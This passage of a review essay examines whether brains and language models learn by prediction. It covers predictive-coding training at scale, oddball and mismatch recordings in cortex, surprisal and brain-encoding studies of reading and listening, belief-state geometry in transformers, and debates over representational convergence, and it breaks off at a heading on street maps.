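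Under predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at 2/3. This leaves the smell unit with a positive error of 1/3, so its connection grows stronger while the other two weaken. With a learning rate that also lowers the expected sound to 0.81, the expected smell falls only to 0.967, so settling first removes two thirds of the interference.

Song and colleagues reported similar advantages in small image-classification tasks. Their networks did better than backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when there were few examples, and when two tasks alternated. Such comparisons are sensitive to the learning rate because settling also shrinks the updates. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026) therefore gives both methods the same starting weights and batches, and picks the best learning rate for each.

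The argument from width counts against this advantage, because if the two methods make the same weight changes in a very wide network, they also cause the same interference. Innocenti and colleagues also note that deep, narrow networks with small starting weights, where predictive coding can learn faster, become unstable as they grow. They leave open whether another scaling could be both stable and different from backpropagation. For now, it is difficult to claim both that a cortical circuit approximates backpropagation because it is wide and that it learns better than backpropagation because it settles first.

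### How far predictive-coding networks have been scaled

Settling is slow on ordinary computers. Innocenti and colleagues needed up to 100,000 settling steps per weight update for their deepest networks. Depth also adds delay because information about the output error needs at least one round of local communication per layer. Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, shorten the route by folding a long chain into a grid with shortcuts between neighbours. In a grid of 65,536 units, every unit is at most 258 steps from the output, compared with up to 65,535 in the chain. They have trained only networks of up to 256 such units, on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

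Predictive coding has come closest to matching backpropagation at a realistic size in image recognition. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet collection of photographs. The network's five top-ranked labels did not include the correct one for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% for the same design trained by backpropagation.

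They used *equilibrium propagation* instead of the standard learning rule. This method nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, lets the network settle, and calculates the weight changes from the settled activity. The most accurate version also nudges the output away from the answer and compares the two settled states. As the nudge shrinks, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation, as with the weak pull in the chain. Setting the output activity directly worked about as well on one small set of images but significantly worse on a harder one. The version that scaled was designed to approximate backpropagation's gradient, so its success gives little support to the claimed benefits of departing from that gradient.

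Kerjan and colleagues have shown that a deep classifier can learn through settling. Each layer of their network predicts the next, from photograph to label, whereas in Rao and Ballard's model the higher levels predict the lower ones. A cortex that predicts its own sensory input therefore has a different task from the classifier's.

Potter and Rhodes matched backpropagation on language with a recurrent network of 1.3 million parameters, which reads text one byte at a time and carries a memory forward. After training on Wikipedia articles with their method, the network had a log loss of 1.865 bits per byte on validation text, compared with 1.864 for backpropagation through the whole sequence. Ordinary temporal predictive coding did worse, at 2.020.

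The ordinary version does badly because it treats the previous memory state as fixed, so it accounts for a recurrent weight's latest use but not its effect on earlier states. In a test where the network had to repeat 30 digits after a delay of ten steps, the ordinary version got about 40% right and the improved version got 99.99%. The improved version keeps a running record of how each recurrent weight has influenced the current state, an older technique known as *real-time recurrent learning*. In a fully connected network of 1,000 units, that record would contain a billion numbers, one for each pairing of a unit with one of the million recurrent weights. Potter and Rhodes avoided this by making each unit's memory feed back only to itself.

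The same method translated English into French about as well as backpropagation, scoring 20.23 against 20.29 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Ordinary temporal predictive coding scored 4.75. Each method was trained only once. In all these comparisons, the record of past influence closed the gap with backpropagation, but predictive coding does not itself supply that record.

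Work on transformers is less advanced. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) says it was still unknown whether predictive coding could train a standard transformer. Innocenti and colleagues have since tried it on a 12-block transformer that predicted Shakespeare's text character by character. The updates pointed in almost the same direction as backpropagation's, but training lasted only 100 steps, far too few to produce a competent language model. Attention also compares every pair of tokens in the text, so the calculation was not fully local. These experiments show that predictive coding can train a small recurrent network on the same next-token objective as backpropagation, but none shows that it can train anything like a modern chatbot.

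### Predicting representations instead of raw input

The brain might not predict its raw input. A network that predicts the next image from the eye must use capacity on details such as the sheen of a dog's fur, when knowing that the dog is about to pounce would be more useful. In *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026) argue that models trained to reduce local errors at every level tend to learn features that stay too close to the input to identify objects well. They cite PredNet, a large video-prediction network that performed best when trained to reduce only pixel-level errors, and worse when trained to reduce errors at all levels.

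Their alternative, *recurrent predictive learning*, has three parts. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A recurrent network, the integrator, combines successive embeddings into a summary of what has happened so far. A predictor uses that summary to forecast the embedding of a later frame. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual embeddings, so the model never has to reconstruct an image.

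Mohammadi and colleagues trained it on about 5.7 hours of artificial video in which one of eight cartoon animals drifted, turned and bounced off the edges of a square. Simple linear readouts of the integrator then recovered the animal's identity, position, velocity and orientation almost as well as readouts of a network trained with labels. When the predictor instead had to match its own later output, the readouts could still recover identity and position, but velocity and orientation were mostly lost. Forecasting the integrator's later state also worked less well, especially with noisy video, probably because a recurrent network can reduce the prediction error by generating a predictable signal that has little to do with the input.

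Any model of this kind can *collapse*, meaning that it gives every frame the same embedding and so predicts it perfectly. The main safeguard here is a "stop-gradient", which uses the error to adjust the forecast but not to make the target easier to predict.

eLife published the paper in May 2026 with an editors' assessment that called the idea valuable and the evidence incomplete. One of the three reviewers whose reports accompany the preprint by Mohammadi and colleagues objected that the animals' movements were extremely predictable. Real movement is often uncertain, and the reviewer expected the model to ignore it and learn only what stays the same, pointing to weaker results on natural video. The reviewer also thought that the paper overstated its novelty, since machine-learning researchers already used this type of prediction, and that it did not explain what a stop-gradient would correspond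 to in a brain. Another reviewer could not tell whether the comparison with brain recordings used the embedding, the summary or the error, and noted that the paper hardly discussed how a brain could train the recurrent part.

Mohammadi and colleagues replied that a faster learning rate for the predictor and a target without memory were also important for preventing collapse. This makes the training easier to understand but leaves the biological question open.

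The objection about uncertain movement also shows a difference between this model and next-token training. Suppose a ball is equally likely to go left or right, and the two outcomes have embeddings of −1 and +1. The forecast with the lowest squared error on average is 0, which corresponds to neither outcome. A language model predicting between two equally likely words would give each a probability of one half. If cortex learns by predicting its own representations in this way, the proof that log loss favours the Bayesian predictor does not apply to it, because its errors are not computed from a probability distribution over its inputs.

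### Looking for error signals in cortex

Both the versions that predict raw input and those that predict representations need an error signal. If cortex contains the error units of the classical circuit, those units should respond less to predicted stimuli than to unpredicted ones.

Recordings often show weaker responses to predictable stimuli, but these are hard to interpret. A neuron that has just responded to a tone often responds less to the same tone a moment later because it has *adapted*. A repeated tone is also easy to predict, so an experiment that plays "x x x x" many times and then inserts a "Y" cannot distinguish adaptation from expectation.

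The *local-global oddball* test separates them. The experimenter plays the tone sequence "x x x Y" until the listener expects the final Y, then occasionally plays "x x x x". The last x is unexpected even though it repeats the tone before it.

| Final tone | Change from previous tone? | Expected? | Response if adaptation explains it | Response if prediction error explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
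| Y, in the usual sequence | Yes | Yes | Strong | Weak |
| x, in the rare sequence | No | No | Weak | Strong |

Evidence for predictive coding is weaker for the global oddball, in the second row. Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, had ten language models rate how far 31 papers agreed with predictive coding's main claims. Support for errors travelling up the cortex averaged 0.51 for local oddballs and about 0.16 lower for global ones. Support for suppression by prediction fell much less. These scores are only a rough guide, because some of the papers are theoretical and support the theory without adding recordings, such as the influential 2012 proposal that matched predictive coding to the layers of cortex.

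The clearest outlier was an experiment by Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who recorded the firing of neurons in mice and monkeys during a visual version of the test. Early visual areas showed little error signal for the global oddball, and the signals that did appear were mainly in higher areas. According to Nejat and colleagues, the experiment's conclusions differed from the rest of the literature much more for global oddballs than for local ones. If the result holds generally, many of the "error" responses in early sensory cortex are adaptation. The result counts less against the idea that higher areas detect violations of a learned sequence.

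Experiments on expectations based on an animal's own movement have given stronger evidence of prediction errors in early visual cortex. Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) put mice in a virtual tunnel whose walls moved past as the animals ran. When they briefly stopped the walls while a mouse was still running, some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly, and more than when the mouse watched a replay of the same scene. Because the replay contained the same visual change, adaptation to the images can't easily explain the difference. The signal depended on a mismatch between what the mouse was doing and what it saw, much as one would expect from Helmholtz's account of eye movements.

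A neural signal can depend on expectation without being the difference between input and prediction that predictive coding describes. Furutachi and colleagues (2024) recorded from the same part of the brain in mice that had learned which patterns to expect along a virtual corridor. An unexpected pattern mainly strengthened the responses of the neurons that were already most selective for it. Furutachi and colleagues concluded that the brain was amplifying the unexpected input, not signalling general surprise or the difference between input and prediction. The amplification required both signals from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and a class of inhibitory neurons that let those signals through by silencing other inhibitory neurons.

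The stronger response alone doesn't rule out error units, because an error unit for vertical stripes should also respond more when there is no prediction of them to subtract. The circuit fits predictive coding less well, because the extra response came from added excitation, while in the textbook version it would come from removing a prediction that suppresses the neuron.

*Predictive learning*, an online chapter on computational neuroscience, proposes a different role for the pulvinar and uses no error neurons. Neurons deep in the cortex first project a prediction onto the pulvinar through many weak connections. Then, roughly every tenth of a second, a burst through a few strong connections replaces the prediction with activity representing what actually happened. The error is the change from the first pattern to the second, and each synapse changes according to the difference between its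 activity before and after the burst. This resembles equilibrium propagation, which also learns from differences between states of one network.

The chapter argues that researchers have no direct evidence for a separate population of error neurons. It also points out that such neurons face a difficulty because firing rates cannot be negative. To signal errors in both directions, a brain would need one population for "more than expected" and another for "less than expected", or a steady background rate that could rise or fall. The mismatch responses in running mice make the claim of no direct evidence look too strong, though a neuron that responds to a mismatch may also have other functions.

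The chapter also criticizes a 2026 experiment in which Seignette and colleagues showed mice complete and partly covered pictures. With repeated exposure to the complete pictures, the less selective neurons became quieter while the most selective ones kept firing. When part of a picture was hidden, top-down signals from higher areas drove a distinct set of neurons. The chapter takes this as poor support for predictive coding and notes that in monkeys, neurons in a higher visual area keep the same order of preferences when part of an object is covered. Even so, the mouse result is evidence that top-down signals reach neurons whose own part of the picture is missing. Researchers would need to record the same connections before and after learning to find out whether the brain subtracts those signals from the input, and whether the difference then changes any synapse.

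## Next-word prediction in the listening and reading brain

Researchers can use recordings from mice to test whether cortex signals prediction errors, but they need human subjects to test whether the brain predicts words. They compare people with language models in two main ways. In the first, they use a model to calculate how probable each word of a text was, then check whether people read the improbable words more slowly or respond to them more strongly. In the second, they check whether they can predict brain activity from a model's internal activity. Researchers have found clear links between models and people with both methods. It is harder to determine whether these links exist because brains and models share an objective.

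### Surprisal

Researchers who study reading call the log loss on a single word its *surprisal*. *Surprisal theory*, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. In a typical test, people press a key to reveal each word of a text, and researchers check whether surprisal predicts the time between key presses after allowing for word length and frequency. In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Levy found that reading time rises almost linearly with surprisal, so halving a word's probability adds about the same delay whether the word was likely or unlikely.

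Levy gave the theory a Bayesian rationale. Suppose a reader is considering four equally likely sentences, and the next word rules out three of them. The word had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The KL divergence between the reader's new and old beliefs is also 2 bits. The two are always equal if each hypothesis specifies every word of the sentence, but they can differ otherwise. In the home-town example, "wee" had a surprisal of 2.15 bits, but it changed the listener's beliefs about the speaker's town by only 0.55 bits. A delay on a surprising word might therefore reflect a change in beliefs about the whole sentence, or just difficulty with the word.

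Brain responses also vary with how predictable a word is. The *N400* is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the start of a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. *The predictive brain* (Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues, 2026) reports electrical and magnetic recordings (EEG and MEG) from 29 people as they listened to a German audiobook. In the 2025 preprint by Kölbl and colleagues, the excerpt lasted about 50 minutes, and the word probabilities came from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Nouns with a probability below 0.5 produced stronger responses than more predictable nouns, from 300 to 450 milliseconds after word onset in EEG and from 500 to 650 milliseconds in MEG.

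Kölbl and colleagues also sorted the 1,376 nouns into ten groups by probability. The groups' probabilities explained 79% of the variance in their average EEG responses and 75% in their average MEG responses. These percentages would be far lower for single words, because averaging over about 137 nouns and 29 listeners removes most of the noise. BERT estimates a noun's probability partly from the words that follow it, which the listener has not yet heard. The published version adds probabilities from two Llama models, which use only the earlier words, and reaches the same conclusions.

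Surprisal effects show that context affects how people process a word, but they don't show whether this effect begins before the word arrives or only afterwards. A listener may predict "dram" after "a wee", or may predict nothing and find "dram" easy to fit into the sentence once they hear it.

### Predicting the brain from a model

The second method begins with a recording of someone's brain activity while they read or hear a text. Researchers give the same text to a language model and take the list of numbers, or vector, that one of its layers produces for each word. They use part of the recording to fit a linear map from these vectors to the brain's responses. They then use the map to predict the responses in the rest of the recording, and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. Since recordings are noisy, some studies divide this correlation by an estimate of the highest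 correlation any model could reach.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models in this way on three sets of recordings, each from about ten people or fewer. For isolated sentences, the best transformers predicted nearly all the activity that was predictable in principle. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit the brain recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44, while scores on other language tasks had no clear relationship with fit. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction also shapes the brain's language system.

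In 2023, Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues analyzed brain scans of 304 people who had listened to short stories. They estimated brain activity from GPT-2's vector for the current word. Adding its vectors for later words in the story improved the estimates, most of all when the added words were about eight words ahead. The words that helped most were further ahead for frontal and parietal areas than for temporal areas. They concluded that the brain predicts over several timescales, while GPT-2 learns only from the next token.

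*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2024 reanalysis of the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. The reanalysis attributed much of the match between models and brains to how researchers had divided the data into training and test sets, and to the similarity between successive brain measurements. If neighbouring measurements are split between the two sets, a map can score well by identifying the passage a measurement came from.

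Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls to three collections of brain recordings. To pass the first test, a model's features had to predict brain activity better than several controls, including random features and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 414 comparisons passed. But only 35 had positive scores before Jia applied the controls, whereas many earlier studies found positive scores. Jia's checks showed that the analysis could detect an artificial signal and similarities between repeated brain recordings, but it may still have been too insensitive to detect a real match with a language model.

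Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth argued in 2024 that even a real match between language models and brain activity would not show that the brain is trained to predict words. Knowing whether "bank" refers to a river or a business helps with predicting the next word, translating the sentence and deciding how to respond to it, so networks trained for any of these purposes might learn similar features. Antonello and Huth found that a representation's ability to transfer to other language tasks explained its fit to the brain at least as well as its ability to predict the next word did. The layers best at predicting the next word were also worse at predicting brain activity than earlier layers.

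The second finding is weaker evidence than the first, because a model's last layers have to convert its internal representations into scores for tens of thousands of tokens, a step that a brain predicting meanings would not need. The first finding is a more serious problem for Schrimpf and colleagues because it offers another explanation for their correlation of 0.44.

The order in which a model and a brain process a word might be more informative than the overall match. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, tested 22 models on MEG recordings from three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. For each of nine layers in a model, they found how long after the start of a word the layer best matched the brain. Early layers matched early responses, and deeper layers matched later ones. On average across nine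 models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained networks did not show this pattern.

| Model and test | Correlation between layer depth and time of best match |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2, no earlier context | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2, 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
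| Llama 3, most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, most surprising quarter of words | 0.83 |

The shared order was slightly weaker for surprising words than for predictable ones, but the timing of the layers did not differ significantly between the two. If the order depended on anticipating each word correctly, it should break down for surprising words, so Raugel and colleagues conclude that word predictability alone does not explain it. With only nine layers to compare, however, the test could have missed a moderate effect. BERT and a similar model, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, matched the brain about as well overall as the next-word predictors, but the order of their layers matched less well. The overall match therefore does not establish next-word prediction as the brain's objective, although reading in one direction may help produce the shared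 order.

### Looking for a prediction before the word

Brain activity recorded before a word begins might settle whether listeners predict it. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The vector for an upcoming word predicted brain activity better than chance as early as two seconds before the word began, and these predictions were more accurate for more predictable words. Goldstein and colleagues took both results as signs that the brain had activated its representation of the word in advance.

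In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) found both effects in brain recordings from three people listening to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Both effects remained when they replaced the brain activity with vectors for the words being spoken at the time. Text does not make predictions, so the effects can appear even if the brain is not predicting.

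The explanation is that neighbouring words are related. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the activity just before "Holmes" is often a response to "Sherlock". The linear map can learn to predict that response from the vector for "Holmes". Suppose, in a simple case, that a feature of each word has a correlation of 0.2 with the brain's response to that word and 0.5 with the same feature of the previous word. The feature will then have a correlation of 0.1 with the response to the previous word, even if the listener anticipates nothing. In the recordings, even random vectors, one assigned to each word, predicted activity from before the word began.

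Schönmann and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing from each vector everything that the previous word's vector could predict. The corrected vectors no longer predicted the vectors of earlier words, but still predicted the sound of those words. A correction like this therefore cannot guarantee that a match with earlier brain activity comes from the listener's forecast. In a second set of recordings, from 27 people who heard a computer-generated voice, predictable words had no advantage in either the brain activity or the sound.

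This is a strong objection to one method, but it does not show that people fail to predict words. Schönmann and colleagues say that other evidence supports prediction. They suggest looking for cases where the match with earlier brain activity is stronger than the relationship between the words can explain, though they found no such case in their own data.

The same concern applies to the eight-word forecasts, because later words in a story carry information about earlier ones. It also applies to the audiobook study by Kölbl and colleagues, where predictable and unpredictable nouns followed different words. In the preprint, a noun's probability accounted for 47% of the variance in average EEG activity between the ten groups in the last tenth of a second before the noun. This figure has a further problem, because the analysis took the average signal over the second before each noun and subtracted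 it from the whole recording. Activity before the noun could therefore affect the measured response after it.

### Phrases and roles

Next-token training applies the same loss at every position in a text, but the brain may put more effort into predicting some positions than others. Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, measured MEG responses to the surprisal of morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, in three experiments. Surprisal affected the response more strongly for morphemes inside a phrase than for those after a phrase boundary, and the difference depended on how certain the boundary was. Recordings from electrodes in the brains of people listening to English stories confirmed the result.

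In "the old man | sat on the bench", for example, a surprising word in place of "man" should affect the response more than an equally surprising word in place of "sat". According to the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, where some of the work took place, the brain balances the accuracy of its predictions against the limits of working memory (ESI, 2026). A transformer, by contrast, can use every earlier token in its context. The response to surprisal inside phrases is evidence that the brain does predict, though the finding counts against the idea that it predicts every word with equal precision. The institute interprets the finding more broadly, as evidence that the brain is not a next-word-prediction machine. Another possible reason for the weaker response after a boundary is that the listener is still working out the meaning of the phrase that just ended.

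In another test, based on word order, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025, *When word order matters*) scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Some pairs of sentences used nearly the same words in different roles. For example, in one sentence a cameraman brings equipment to a director, and in the other the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

Fodor and colleagues compared similarities instead of fitting a map. For each pair of sentences, they measured the similarity between the two patterns of brain activity and between a model's two representations, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The table gives the results in the brain's language areas for the 918 pairs whose sentences shared much of their vocabulary.

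| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with the brain |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 |

A negative correlation means that the model tends to treat sentences as similar when the brain treats them as different. The transformers did better than the averaged word vectors but worse than the two models that represent roles explicitly, and even the best correlation was small.

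The result is weaker evidence about next-word prediction than it may seem, because several of the transformers Dolan lists were models for representing whole sentences and were trained differently from models such as GPT-2. Fodor and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a next-word predictor, one layer at a time. Its second and third layers after the input correlated slightly positively with the brain, and the later layers correlated negatively. The similarity measure also gives no special weight to the part of a vector that records who did what, so a model could store this information clearly and still score badly. Fodor and colleagues themselves used GPT-4 to label the roles for their best-scoring model. Their evidence is therefore about how transformers organise the meaning of a sentence, and does not imply that language models cannot tell the roles apart.

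### Why a better predictor can be a worse model of a reader

In the tests by Raugel and colleagues, larger models matched brain recordings better, up to a plateau. But in 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that as models grew and their next-word predictions improved, their surprisal values became worse at predicting how long people took to read each word. The larger models especially underestimated the time people spent on names.

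Suppose, using invented figures, that each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to reading time, and an article mentions a little-known politician by surname. A small model gives the surname a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal, and so predicts a delay of 40 milliseconds. A large model, whose training data included the name many times, gives it a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, and so predicts 16 milliseconds. If the reader has never heard of the politician, the small model's estimate will probably be closer. Later work by Oh, Schuler and a colleague supported this explanation by finding that the advantage of larger models was greatest on rare words. Oh and Schuler also found that surprisal fitted reading times best after models had trained on about two billion tokens, which is very little by current standards.

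People and models could still share an objective. Two Bayesian predictors with the same prior will make different forecasts if one has seen far more data, and the one with less data should give rare names a lower probability. But researchers can't treat a lower log loss as a sign that a model is more like a human reader.

Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, argue that surprisal describes people's behaviour well but does not provide a mechanism for understanding sentences. They trained one small network on sentences from an artificial grammar and another on the same sentences with the words shuffled. Sentence structure reduced the average surprisal from 2.88 to 1.86 bits, yet the two networks' surprisal values had a correlation of 0.92. With film and television subtitles, the correlation was 0.91. Most of the variation in surprisal therefore came from how common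 each word was. Surprisal's good fit to reading times could also come largely from word frequency, so it would be weak evidence about how readers use grammar.

In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to treating different models' probabilities as interchangeable. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, but the two models reached them differently. In GPT-2, the probabilities of likely words changed sharply between the last two layers, while in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. Supporters of surprisal theory see its neutrality about such details as an advantage, because the theory belongs to Marr's computational level. That defends the claim that processing effort depends on probability, but it doesn't justify inferring from a model's good fit that the brain represents sentences as the model does.

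### Guessing words and learning a language

Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people who had not taken part in the brain recordings to guess each next word of the podcast. On average, they were right 28% of the time. The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability that GPT-2 gave it, so people and the model largely agreed about which words were easy to predict. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even fairly small language models at guessing the next token in web text. Part of the difference may come from the task, since people don't normally divide text into tokens or stop to guess after each one.

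Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they compared models with human completions of 3,085 sentences. The highest correlation was 0.452, and agreement was worse for completions that few people gave. Their data include many rare answers, whose frequencies are hard to estimate from a limited number of participants.

Guessing experiments also measure something different from log loss. If 30% of people complete a sentence with "hive", each person may have given "hive" a probability of 0.3, or 30% of them may have been certain of it and the rest certain of something else. Researchers can read a language model's probabilities directly, but a single guess shows only which word a person thought most likely. These experiments therefore cannot show whether an individual's expectations match the posterior predictive.

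Language models learn from far more language than people do. A common estimate is that a child has heard up to about 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses to sentences almost as well as one trained on far more. Next-word training can therefore produce the features that predict these responses from about as many words as a child hears. But the result suggests that a model's match to brain responses depends little on most of what it learns from the additional text. Comparing word counts also leaves out much of a child's evidence, since children see what people are talking about, act on it and get replies.

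There is fairly strong evidence that adults use context to process likely words more easily, and the effects follow the probabilities from language models quite closely. It is less certain that adults forecast specific words in advance. The evidence that people learn language by prediction is much thinner, because these studies measure adults who already know the language. An adult who had learned it some other way could still know which words are likely and find them easier to read.

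Alice Hodapp and Milena Rabovsky ran a more relevant experiment in 2021, testing whether a surprising word changes what a person does later. Participants read sentences containing expected or unexpected words, and later identified words faster if those words had been unexpected in the sentences. This benefit was larger in people whose N400 had differed more between expected and unexpected words. One would expect this if the N400 reflected an error that drives learning, but the participants already knew the words. To show that children learn grammar or vocabulary in this way, researchers would have to measure children's prediction errors over months and test whether those errors predict what each child learns next.

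## Whether the two kinds of prediction build the same world model

Brains and language models may not end up with similar knowledge, even if both learn by prediction. The argument that they do has three premises: good prediction requires tracking the hidden causes of the input, brains and language models receive input from the same world, and any two systems that predict this input well must represent its causes in the same way. Alexander's tiger example supports the first premise, but he assumes the other two.

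Good predictors need not have similar internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models from a family that includes language models can make nearly identical predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. This holds even for models arbitrarily close to the maximum likelihood. For example, errors on rare tokens barely change KL divergence. If a token has a probability of one in a million and a model assigns it one in a billion, the loss rises by about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. But the token's raw score must change by about 6.9, which may require a quite different internal vector. In the paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, so networks may converge for reasons other than low loss.

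The premise about a shared world needs qualifying too, because text records only what people chose to write. A news report that a bridge has closed depends on the bridge, but also on what the journalist knew and thought worth mentioning, so predicting news reports well requires tracking all of these. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares the training text to overheard conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, setting and group of speakers. If a woman in the text draws her sword and threatens heretics, the source could be medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a predictor has to allow for each. A brain receives its input from one body in one place, so it seldom has to work out which world it is in. Kulveit and colleagues still expect a language model to learn a great deal about the world, because language reflects it. That is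 plausible, but the model would also contain much about writers and genres that an animal has no use for.

### Belief states

The claim that prediction requires tracking hidden causes has the best experimental support. Suppose a source repeats a three-step cycle in which it emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or a 1 at random. A reader who joins partway through does not know where in the cycle the source is, and so assigns each position a probability of 1/3.

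If the reader then sees a 1, it came either from the step that always emits 1, with probability 1/3, or from the random step, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first is twice as likely, so the source's next step is the random one with probability 2/3 and the one that always emits 0 with probability 1/3. This distribution over the source's hidden states is the reader's *belief state*, which the reader updates by Bayes' rule after each new token.

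| Tokens seen | Probability that the source is about to emit 0 / 1 / a random token | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequences 1, 0 and 0, 1 give the same best forecast of the next token, but different belief states and different forecasts of the token after that. A transformer could fail to represent this difference at the current position and still compute the correct belief state at the next one, since it has access to all the earlier tokens. Low next-token loss therefore does not require the network to represent the whole belief state at every position.

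Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found that small transformers represent belief states, the probabilities a Bayesian reader would assign to a source's hidden states. They trained one transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state for this source is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one hidden state, and the points a Bayesian reader can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct belief states, and the mapped activity reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent all the activity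 to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

Another source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same forecast for the next token. Distances between belief states in the network's activity closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all the layers to find this geometry. The final layer alone did not contain all of it, presumably because that layer only has to produce the next forecast.

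These readouts show that the information is present but don't establish that the network uses it. The sources were also tiny, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a single hidden Markov model generated the whole toy language, so the result may not carry over to real language. It proposes hiding a variable with known behaviour in ordinary-looking text instead. It also cites a follow-up in which several hidden processes generated the text together and a transformer kept a separate belief state for each, in nearly perpendicular directions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that the geometry also appears in large language models.

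### Whether different networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the reasoning to brains: if brains share this model too, whatever brings networks closer to it should also make them match brain recordings better.

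Whether two world models count as the same depends largely on how similarity is measured. Suppose one network places "cat", "lion", "car" and "lorry" at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the gap between the animals and the vehicles is 9 in the first and 2 in the second. The networks therefore match perfectly on a measure that compares nearest neighbours, but not on one that compares distances.

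*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that similarity scores can be higher by chance when models are larger or when scores from many pairs of layers are combined. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. The tendency of larger models to have more similar overall geometry then largely disappeared, but their tendency to have more similar nearest neighbours remained. They gave the weaker claim that remained the name "Aristotelian" hypothesis.

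Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself may have removed the trend in overall geometry. The scores are maxima over layers, and Shi and colleagues show that calibrating a maximum can have this effect. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864, where 1 is a perfect match) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models agreed most in the layers that process the input and on problems where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data, and compares it to mammalian vision, where early visual areas are much alike across species but the systems that plan and decide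 are not. The high score for untrained models mainly shows that models can score high on this measure without learning anything, since random networks of the same design transform their input in similar ways. It does not rule out that training also adds some shared knowledge of the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the modest reading that different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, but objects to concluding from this that there is a single underlying reality. A more practical problem for the comparison with brains is that all these models learned from data that people produced or selected. They could agree because they have copied human categories, in which case we would learn little from their agreement about what prediction alone produces.

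### Street maps

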